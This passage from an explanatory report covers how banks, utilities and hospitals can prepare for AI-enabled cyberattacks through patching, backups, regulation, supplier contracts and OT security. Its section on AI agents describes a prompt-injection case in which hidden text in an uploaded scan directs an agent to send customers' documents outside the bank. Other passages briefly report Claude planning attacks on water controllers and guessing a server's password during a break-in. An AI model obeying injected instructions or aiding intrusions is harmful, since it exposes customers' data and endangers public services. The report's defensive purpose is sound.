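Sagraves also advises organisations to measure how fast they fix flaws rather than only counting them. A bank's board cannot learn from a count how long flaws stayed open, and counts can also mislead. The security company Synack reported that the number of flaws found at its financial customers fell by 6% in 2025, to 3,215, but the share that were high or critical rose from 28.6% to 31.4%. The number of serious flaws therefore rose by about 3%.

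### Containing flaws that cannot be patched yet

Sometimes no patch exists for a flaw. In May, Google's threat researchers announced the first case they had identified of an attacker using an AI-developed technique to exploit an unpublished flaw, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). In other cases, a patch exists but the bank can't install it without breaking something important.

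A compensating control limits the harm in the meantime. For the upload program, the bank could put a filter in front of the server that rejects any file name longer than 200 characters. This blocks the known exploit without changing the program, but an attacker may find a way around it. The bank could also stop the server from connecting to anything except the one folder where it leaves documents. An intruder who took over the server could still steal the documents on it, but would find it much harder to reach customers' accounts. As a last resort, the bank could switch off uploads and ask customers to bring their papers to a branch.

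Buch advises banks to assume "that perimeter defences will be breached". Dividing a network into separate parts takes a long time, so a bank should start before it needs to contain a particular flaw. It can begin with systems too old to patch, which Buch wants banks to replace or protect with additional controls.

### Recovering from clean backups

If prevention fails, the bank has to rebuild its systems from backups. Suppose an intruder gets in and hides a back door on 1 March, then locks the bank's records on 20 March. The 19 March backup is complete but contains the back door, so the bank needs the clean one from 28 February, which lacks nearly three weeks of transactions. If the bank also keeps a separate, protected record of transactions, it can restore the February system and then add the missing ones. Before reconnecting, it must also patch the flaw the intruder used, or the intruder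 can return the same way.

Backups also need protection from intruders. A bank can keep copies that even someone with an administrator's password cannot alter or delete for a fixed period. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects New York's financial regulator to ask whether banks have tested their backups for "integrity, immutability, and restorability".

A bank should test its backups by restoring its systems onto empty machines and timing the process from start to finish. It may find that it can restore its account records in six hours but nobody can log in, because the system that checks passwords was not in the backup.

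### Working without a supplier or a payment channel

The bank should also practise operating for a day when its main software supplier is unreachable. Staff would have to decide, for instance, how much cash customers may withdraw when nobody can see current balances. If the bank has 20,000 customers and allows each to withdraw $300, it could need $6 million in cash, and it should find out beforehand whether it can get that much.

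A second exercise could cover the loss of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Staff would list the day's payments by deadline and by the harm a delay would cause, then see how many they could send another way. They would also need a paper list of phone numbers for the banks expecting money from them.

Buch suggests exercises that simulate fast attacks on many systems at once, destructive attacks and the loss of a cloud service. The ESAs similarly point out that existing plans often assume only one system fails. An intruder with a capable model might exploit flaws in several systems in the same night, including the bank's planned backup.

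### What European supervisors require

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) legally requires banks to manage technology risks, test their systems, handle and report incidents, and supervise their technology suppliers.

On 7 July 2026 the ECB wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). They include the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026). The ECB asked for an action plan by 31 October "outlining concrete measures to strengthen relevant controls", with staff, money and deadlines for each measure. The banks could set later dates for finishing the work, so the headline of Pape's article, that they had to "fix AI cyber gaps" by 31 October, overstates the demand. But the ECB also told them to deal "without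 delay" with weaknesses that supervisors had already found.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), an industry body, argued that inspections and questionnaires take up the time of the specialists who fix flaws. It asked the ECB to cancel its 2026 questionnaire on technology risk and to delay inspections and simulated attacks. Buch moved the questionnaire's deadline from September to February 2027 and promised to consider other changes case by case. Delaying the questionnaire but deciding the rest case by case seems right, because a simulated attack may reveal a dangerous flaw that a bank has ranked too low.

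The ECB's latest annual review found technology and cybersecurity weaknesses at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). The review came out on 20 November, three weeks after the plans were due, so it is better evidence of how much work remained than of the plans' quality. On 7 December Buch said the ECB was still assessing the plans, EconoTimes reported. She intends to share the findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*.

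The ESAs' list of protective measures is only guidance. They say it "does not establish additional requirements" and want each firm to consider its size and risks.

### Guidance in Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May urging firms to fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", prepare for many flaws in suppliers' software, and consider whether they have suitable insurance. The authorities say in a closing note that they do not intend "to introduce new expectations", but the existing rules on operational resilience still apply. A bank that ignored the advice and then failed to recover from an attack would therefore be in a weak position.

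New York's Department of Financial Services sent two letters on 21 May with advice on faster patching, suppliers, login security and backups. The advice "does not establish new legal requirements", but the state's cybersecurity regulation already requires the companies it covers to carry out risk assessments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the department often follows such letters with targeted enforcement. It expects examiners to ask whether a company has updated its risk assessment for AI and set shorter deadlines for fixing flaws.

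Federal bank regulators have been less specific. In late May, Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that they had set no formal expectations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had recommended "multifactor authentication and timely patch management" in its spring risk report (quoted in regreport.info, *New AI products on market present possible risks, benefits*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 1 May that regulators would "continue to consider effective supervisory approaches". By October, regulators were questioning banks about their use of AI. The Treasury's clearinghouse for flaws is voluntary, as is its April advice to use Mythos.

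| Authority | Binding rules | Requests and advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | DORA | Action plan by 31 October; old weaknesses fixed without delay |
| ESAs | DORA | Examples of ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks |
| Bank of England and FCA | Operational resilience rules | Faster repairs, supplier checks, quick recovery |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | State cybersecurity regulation | Shorter repair deadlines, stronger logins, tested backups |
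| US federal bank regulators | General duty to run a safe bank; notice of serious incidents within 36 hours | Stronger logins and timely patching; questions about AI use |
| US Treasury | No new rule | Search for flaws with AI; voluntary reports to the clearinghouse |

On 16 July the three federal banking agencies announced that examiners could review highly sensitive material at the bank instead of transferring it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). An examiner might ask to see the ranked list of 1,000 findings, and a copy on a government computer would give thieves a second place to steal it. The bank has to identify what it considers highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and detailed results of simulated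 attacks as examples.

### Suppliers and contracts

Outside suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, EconoTimes reported, citing the ECB. Buch writes that banks remain "fully accountable" for the risks of hiring suppliers to run their systems.

A contract gives the bank some control. DORA specifies terms that financial firms must have in their contracts with technology suppliers, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* notes. A bank renewing a contract in 2027 could ask for much more than the usual promise of reasonable security:

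- a current list of the components in the supplier's software
- regular scans with a recent AI model, and a summary of the results
- notice of a serious flaw within a day, even if the patch isn't ready
- a deadline for patching flaws that an intruder can reach from outside
- a joint recovery exercise every year

The contract should also let the supplier install an emergency patch without waiting weeks for the bank's approval. A supplier might write a patch in two days and then wait a month while 400 banks each test it separately.

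Suppliers with few competitors can refuse such terms, so supervisors also oversee some of them directly. The ESAs oversee the technology suppliers that matter most to the EU's financial system and plan to include AI threats in their 2027 examinations. In the United States, the OCC examines some services that outside companies provide to banks, often jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, according to the OCC's *2026 Cybersecurity Report* (2026). Some suppliers act voluntarily, such as Broadridge, which provides technology to much of the financial industry and joined Project Glasswing in June to search its own systems.

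### How a small bank can do this

Of the 961 banks that the OCC supervises, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets. Many small banks rent their most important software, including the ledger of customers' accounts, from a core-software supplier. Such a bank can't scan the ledger's code and doesn't need to. It mainly needs to know which security work the supplier does and do the rest itself.

Suppose a bank with two technology staff lists 60 systems and finds that its core supplier runs 45 of them. Of the remaining 15, outsiders can reach four: email, the website, remote access for employees and the upload server. The two staff can start with those four, set up automatic updates where possible and give every employee a stronger login. For the other 45, they can ask the supplier when it last scanned the software with a current AI model, how many serious flaws are still open, how soon it installs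 patches, and when it last restored the bank's data and how long that took.

A supplier may give one small bank only a polite reply, but it has good reason to answer properly if 400 customers send the same questions through their user group, and it has to write the answers only once. In late 2025, the OCC asked for comments on the "barriers" small banks face when dealing with core suppliers, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report November 2025* (2025).

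The bank should also keep a daily copy of its customers' balances somewhere the supplier's systems can't reach, so it could still pay out some cash if an attack shut the supplier down. Community banks can also ask for the help with security tools that the June executive order told agencies to give them.

### Sharing warnings

If an intruder attacks one bank with an unknown exploit, a prompt warning could protect hundreds of others within a day. In the United States, banks exchange such warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which has also published advice on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery and on suppliers. Britain's counterpart for this work, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, published guidance for firms in June.

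A useful warning includes the intruder's internet addresses, the product under attack and a way to block the exploit, but it doesn't have to name the victim. Banks should agree with their lawyers beforehand on what staff may send, because a legal review that starts after an attack is discovered will probably finish too late.

### Giving AI agents access

An AI agent that can fix flaws could also do serious damage. Suppose a bank lets an agent read customers' uploaded documents and change files on the server. A criminal uploads a scan with an instruction in tiny text to copy other customers' documents to an outside address. The agent may follow it, because language models cannot reliably distinguish text to process from commands to obey. This attack, called prompt injection, can work even if the bank's conventional software has no flaws.

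The bank can limit the damage by giving the agent as little access as possible. An agent that searches for flaws can work on a copy of the code, with no customer data, passwords or internet connection. A person should approve any patch it proposes before the bank installs it. New York's regulator recommends human oversight of AI-generated code at that stage. The agent should have its own login, so staff can see what it did and revoke its access without locking out an employee. The bank should also test these barriers, because OpenAI's barriers failed before the Hugging Face break-in.

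Human approval is slow, and it may be the reason a bank can fix only 40 flaws a week. Staff could relax the requirement for small, reversible changes to unimportant systems once the agent has a good record there, but they should keep it for systems that move money.

U.S. banks have little official guidance on how to prepare. Federal regulators' new guidance on managing model risk does not cover generative or agentic AI, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency says the agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of these systems.

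### Impersonation as a way in

Patching software won't stop a criminal who tricks an employee into granting access. The criminal can clone an executive's voice from a conference video, call the bank's help desk and ask it to register a new phone for login codes. If the help desk employee agrees, the criminal gets the executive's access.

New York's regulator advises firms to allow changes to login devices only through authorised processes with strong identity checks. For example, if a caller claiming to be an executive asks for a change, the help desk could call the executive back on the number in the staff directory and require a manager to confirm the request. Staff need permission to refuse an angry caller, even one who sounds like the chief executive.

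The regulator also recommends logins that resist phishing. If an employee types a six-digit code into a fake page, the criminal can use it on the real one within seconds. A hardware security key signs a message tied to the website's address, so whatever it sends to a fake site is useless on the real one, even if the employee was fooled by a convincing AI-written email.

The bank can require a second employee to confirm any large transfer to a new account through a separate channel before approving it. Buch wants training to reach customers and business partners too, since criminals can impersonate the bank to them.

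### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Banks use cryptography to keep data secret and to prove that a payment or software update is genuine. Many banking systems do both with public-key methods that a powerful quantum computer could break. The December findings have made the move to post-quantum methods more urgent, but banks can't look up which of their systems are affected because Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the algorithms.

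Some data is at risk before anyone can break the encryption, because an attacker can record it now and decrypt it later. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca tells a bank when it is too late to wait:

Years the data must stay secret + years the switch will take > years until someone can break the encryption

Suppose a bank's loan files must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption takes 4 years, and someone will be able to break the current encryption 8 years from now. A file the bank sends just before it finishes the switch must stay secret until year 14, but an attacker who recorded it can read it from year 8. Nobody knows when someone will actually be able to break the encryption, and the bank can't control that date, but it can switch sooner or keep less data.

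Forged signatures are a different problem, since recording an old signature doesn't help an attacker. The bank only has to replace the signature method before anyone breaks it, but that could take years if the method is built into a cash machine's hardware.

The bank can start with the same kind of list it made for its software, adding the cryptographic method each system uses and who can change it. *Report Outlines Practical Approach to Prioritising Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in Financial Services* summarises a method that Europol and its partners published for ranking which systems to switch first. The bank also needs to test the new methods, because their signatures are larger and an old program may not have reserved enough space. A common signature today takes up 64 bytes, while one made with NIST's main post-quantum standard takes at least 2,420.

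The bank can combine an old method with a new one when agreeing on secret keys, so that an attacker has to break both. This is sensible because new methods can have weaknesses too, as researchers found when they attacked HAWK with Mythos Preview. The bank can also design its systems so that staff can replace a method without rewriting the whole program.

Few banks seem ready to switch to post-quantum cryptography. Deloitte's *Post-Quantum Readiness for Swiss Financial Institutions* reports that 8% of Swiss institutions have a plan for the switch, although the Swiss regulator expects all of them to have one by mid-2027. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, so it may benefit from a low figure, but most institutions would lack a plan even if the true share were several times higher.

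In July, Buch told euro-area banks that the switch "must start now". The ECB is preparing a letter asking the largest ones to report their progress and move faster, according to a Financial Times story described by Καρδαμπίκης (2026), in *ΕΚΤ*. The story cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a rushed switch could cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion, more than a gradual one would.

Switching to new cryptographic methods will compete with patching for the same specialists. Exploitable flaws in internet-facing servers should still come first, because an intruder can use them now. But listing the cryptographic methods the bank uses takes relatively little time and can be done alongside patching. A small bank will get most of the new methods from its core supplier, so it should ask now for a delivery date and write that date into the next contract.

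## How utilities, hospitals and other operators can prepare

Utilities and hospitals need to make some changes to the bank's routine of listing, ranking and patching before using it, because a mistake in their systems can do more harm. A bank can take its upload server out of service for an hour to install a patch, and if the patch goes wrong, customers may have to wait a day to send their documents. At a water utility, a mistake in the computers that control the pumps can empty a water tower or send untreated water to homes.

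### Why patching often has to wait

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls pumps and valves. Utilities expect these controllers to last for decades. To patch one, staff may have to stop the equipment, load the new software and test every alarm and valve before restarting. Many plants can do this only during a few weeks of low demand each year. If the controller's maker has gone out of business, there will probably never be a patch.

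Security software can usually list the devices on an office network by probing each one without harm, but an old controller in a plant may crash when it receives a message it wasn't built to handle. Staff often have to list plant equipment by walking around with a clipboard or using tools that only listen to network traffic.

Patching may protect industrial equipment less than it protects a bank's systems. Modbus, a common method of sending commands to industrial equipment, has no password check in its basic form. A controller that uses it will carry out any valid command it receives, even if its software has no flaws. An intruder needs only a way to reach the controller, so operators often gain more by cutting off access than by fixing software.

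### The attacks on water systems in July 2026

Hackers targeted more than 100 US water and wastewater systems in July 2026, according to CISA. Many of the systems' controllers were connected directly to cellular modems, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). These modems let staff check a distant pump without driving to it, but they may also let outsiders reach it. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reported that the attacks led to changed passwords, boil-water notices and manual operation.

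More recent research suggests the campaign was much larger. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that the hackers had hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. The hackers locked some operators out and quietly changed machine settings. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, attributes the American attacks to Iran, but federal officials had not named a culprit as of late August.

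Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that many of the affected devices should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. Attackers don't need a frontier model to log in with a default password, but a model can supply the industrial knowledge that many hackers lack. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on tests in which Claude helped plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Basic weaknesses therefore become more dangerous as models improve, although the remedies stay the same.

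### Measures that suit old equipment

The most urgent measure is to take controllers off the public internet, so that hackers scanning for exposed ones can't find them. CISA told operators to do this "as soon as possible" in an alert reprinted in Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*. Unplugging a modem is free, but staff can then no longer check pumps from home. To restore that access safely, a utility can buy a gateway that requires a password and a second proof of identity. The gateway might cost a few thousand dollars.

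A firewall between the office and control networks limits what an intruder can do after an employee falls for a phishing email. In the Monterrey break-in, Claude found a server that linked the two networks and tried to guess its password. A firewall can let readings out of the plant while blocking connections from the office. Most of the cost is paying a contractor to work out which connections the plant needs.

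Suppliers often keep a permanent remote connection to a utility's equipment so they can repair it quickly. If someone steals a supplier's password, every utility it serves may be at risk. A utility can keep the connection switched off and open it only for an agreed repair by a named engineer. Repairs at night will then take longer, because someone at the utility has to be available to open the connection.

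Replacing a default password takes a few minutes per device. Some old controllers have passwords that nobody can change, so they need the firewall most. Staff should keep the new passwords on paper in a safe, in case the only person who knows them is away during an emergency.

If an intruder changes a controller, staff need an offline copy of its program and settings, including the water levels at which each pump starts and stops, and a laptop that can load the copy. They can use the copy to recover from a lockout. They can also catch quiet changes like those in July by comparing the copy with the running controller every month. Making the copies might take a day or two, and a spare controller could cost several thousand dollars.

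Running equipment by hand keeps the service going while staff repair the controls, but few operators could do it for long. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (reported by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Practising costs overtime, but it may reveal that a valve has seized or that nobody on staff still knows the procedure.

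Safety equipment should work even if the controller fails. A float switch can cut the power to a pump when the tank is full, whatever the controller commands. A chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose remains safe even if an intruder sets it to maximum. Such parts are fairly cheap in a new plant but cost more to add later, because an engineer has to design and test the change. Computerised safety systems need a separate network because attackers can get into them too, as they did at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

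### A small utility with two technicians

This example uses a hypothetical water utility that supplies 9,000 people through 3,500 connections. Its two technicians can spare ten hours a week between them for security. The controller at its main well has a serious flaw. A patch exists, but the utility can't shut down the well to install it until November, eleven months from now. The table shows what the technicians could do in the meantime, with hypothetical costs.

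| By | Work | What it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Unplug the modem, replace default passwords, copy the controller's settings, apply for free monitoring | Attacks from the internet; long lockouts | 10 hours and $200 |
| Three months | Install a secure remote link and a firewall, close the supplier's permanent connection, run the well by hand for four hours | Intruders who have broken into the office network or stolen the supplier's password | 90 hours and $12,000 |
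| One year | Install the patch, buy a spare controller, add a float switch, run the well by hand for a weekend | Attacks that use the flaw; physical damage; long outages | 150 hours and $25,000 |

If unplugging the modem means a technician has to drive to the well twice a day, and each round trip takes 40 minutes, the driving adds up to more than nine hours a week. That would use up nearly all the time set aside for security, so the utility should buy the secure remote link first.

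The flaw remains after three months, but it is much harder to exploit. An attacker would have to get through the firewall or the new remote link, take advantage of a supplier's visit, or plug something in at the well. The technicians can reduce the last two dangers by locking the cabinet and lending visiting engineers a clean laptop.

Running the well by hand takes one person around the clock, which is 168 hours a week, or 84 for each of the two technicians. They could manage a weekend, but in a longer outage the utility would need operators from neighbouring utilities, and it should arrange this in advance.

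The whole programme costs $37,200, or about $11 per connection. That seems affordable, but the utility's board has to approve it, and a poor town with leaking pipes may have other urgent uses for the money.

### Why hospitals have fewer choices

A hospital can't simply disconnect its equipment from the network. A scanner has to send images to the doctors who read them, and an infusion pump may rely on the network for dose limits that help prevent overdoses. A hospital also can't pause a patient's ventilator the way the hypothetical utility can stop its well for a few hours while the tank supplies the town.

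Hospital staff usually can't patch a medical device without its maker either. The maker decides which software the device may run, and a hospital that changes the software could lose technical support or affect how the device treats patients. Since 2023, makers seeking approval for new connected devices in the United States have had to show how they will provide security patches. This requirement doesn't help much with an older scanner that a hospital expects to use for another ten years.

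The hospital can instead limit each device's connections. For example, it can put its scanners on a separate part of the network and let them communicate only with the image archive. An intruder who takes over a receptionist's computer then can't reach the scanners directly. Before blocking anything, staff should spend a few weeks recording which messages the new rules would stop, because they might include alarms meant for nurses.

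Nurses and doctors also need a way to work without computers. If a ward prints its medication lists every six hours, the latest copy will be three hours old on average when the system fails. Printing every two hours cuts this to one hour but uses three times as much paper. Wards where treatment changes quickly, such as intensive care, may need the shorter interval.

Sending patients elsewhere is a poor backup for a rural hospital. *Few rural hospitals are using free cybersecurity help, White House says*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists distance from other medical facilities as one reason these hospitals are more vulnerable. A rural hospital should practise keeping its emergency department open without computers, even if it has to postpone other care.

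### What CISA requires and recommends

Executive Order 14409 required CISA to issue directives within 30 days, and the agency published one after eight days. Under Binding Operational Directive 26-04, federal agencies must fix high-risk flaws quickly but may leave others for later. CISA (2026) lists four criteria for ranking a flaw: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they could do afterwards. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*.

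The directive doesn't bind private companies or local utilities, though CISA "strongly encourages all partners to adopt similar actions", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*. A three-day deadline would be impossible for the invented utility, but the directive's criteria still help. Exposure is one of them, and the technicians reduce it by unplugging the modem, which makes the unpatched flaw less urgent.

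In October, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA for a separate directive on control equipment in federal buildings. Greig reported that only 7 of 22 civilian agencies reviewed by a government watchdog had fully met White House requirements to list such equipment, two years after the lists were due. A utility with two technicians will probably need help making such a list, since agencies with their own security staff have struggled to do so.

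### Free services and the staff behind them

The newest help for small water systems is the Water Watch Center, a nongovernmental program run by the National Rural Water Association and the hacker collective DEF CON Franklin. It pays security firms to monitor rural utilities' networks and advise them. It launched in August and was working in 26 states by November (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The service should suit the hypothetical utility, which has nobody to watch its network at night, but a technician would still have to answer the phone and know how to isolate the well.

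The White House has started a similar project, Project Lifeline 250, for hospitals in South Carolina. *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as free help based on earlier work with Texas water systems. Microsoft also offers rural hospitals free security assessments and training. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) announced that eligible hospitals could get free Windows 10 security updates, which should protect old office computers until the hospitals can replace them.

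Free services help only the operators that sign up. By September 2024, about 350 of 1,800 small and rural hospitals had used the help that Microsoft and Google began offering that June. More than 700 had joined Microsoft's programme about 18 months after it started, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative*. That is good progress, but hospitals that join still have to fix any weaknesses an assessment finds.

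CISA's capacity is uncertain after it lost nearly a third of its staff. In September it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). In October it set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). An operator that relies on a CISA service should ask whether that service will continue. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive order leaves unclear who will pay for more tools and services for states and local authorities.

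*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a CyberScoop opinion article by three security specialists, calls for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. This division makes sense because a large utility can hire its own specialists, while a small one may not even have the staff to apply for a grant.

### Rules for power, water and health

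Companies that run the high-voltage power grid face the strictest federal rules. For their more important control systems, they must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have 35 days to install each relevant patch or plan another way to reduce the risk, so the rules already allow for equipment that operators can't patch quickly. The rules mostly don't cover the local networks that deliver power to homes.

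Water utilities have much looser rules. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and prepare an emergency plan. The law doesn't require a firewall or new passwords. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued. Small systems need stricter oversight and more money. Support for both grew after the July attacks, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026).

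Federal health privacy rules require hospitals to protect electronic patient records, back them up and plan for emergencies. The rules focus on information, so a hospital that complies could still have trouble treating patients during a long outage.

### Mandatory incident reporting

Most private operators still have no general duty to report cyberattacks to CISA. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will create one when its final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

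Operators covered by the rule will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people. It would have left out many of the smallest systems, which may have the weakest defences.

A utility may already have to report the same attack to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A single form that CISA passed on to the other agencies would be better still, because the technicians who write the reports are often also repairing the equipment.

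Operators can meanwhile report voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect what they submit from public disclosure. The utility in the example should decide now who will report incidents. A prompt report about a strange change to a pump's settings could help CISA warn other utilities with the same controller.

### How well the measures work

The evidence is strongest for taking equipment off the internet. The July malware communicated directly with exposed devices, so disconnecting them would have blocked that route. But CISA's figure counts only internet-exposed systems, so it can't show how much safer unexposed systems were.

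The effect of passwords is harder to measure. Suppose 80 of 100 victims had default passwords. If 80% of all exposed utilities also had them, the victims were no different from the rest in this respect. But if only 20% did, a utility with default passwords was 16 times as likely to be hacked as one without them. Researchers would need to examine exposed utilities that weren't hacked as well as those that were. Few utilities may volunteer. The victims are also a tiny share of the 152,000 public water systems counted in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

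The evidence on office logins is better. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that a second login step reduced the risk of account takeover by about 99%. Microsoft sells such logins. The study covered its cloud accounts, so the figure may not apply to a supplier's connection to a pump. The case for manual operation and float switches rests mainly on engineering and experience, because nobody counts the attacks that a float switch made harmless.

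### What operators need from model tests

A score on a hacking benchmark is of little use to a technician at a water plant. The invented utility needs to know whether a new model can attack its kind of controller, and what would stop it. A useful warning would fit on one page and contain:

- the products and versions at risk
- the access an attacker needs, such as a place on the office network
- roughly how long the attack took the model and what it cost
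- the measures that stopped the attack in tests
- what to do this week if no patch is available

The warning shouldn't explain how to carry out the attack. This matters more for control equipment than for bank software, because some controllers will never get a patch, and a published exploit could work against them for as long as they are in use. Security firms that monitor many utilities could receive more detail in confidence and use it to recognise the attack.

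Small operators are unlikely to follow an AI laboratory's announcements. They would be better served by the existing channels that Meserole favours, such as the centres where water, power and health organisations share information about threats. The earliest warnings should also include forecasts, because if a utility sets its budget every June, a warning in October may come too late to pay for a firewall before the following summer.

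Testers could also use models to fill gaps in the evidence on defences. They could build a practice water plant and run the same model against it 20 times each with default passwords, with new passwords, and with new passwords plus a firewall. If the model reached the pumps in 15, 12 and one of those runs respectively, a utility with money for one improvement would have a good reason to buy the firewall. The AI Security Institute already has a practice range with industrial equipment that could serve as a starting point.
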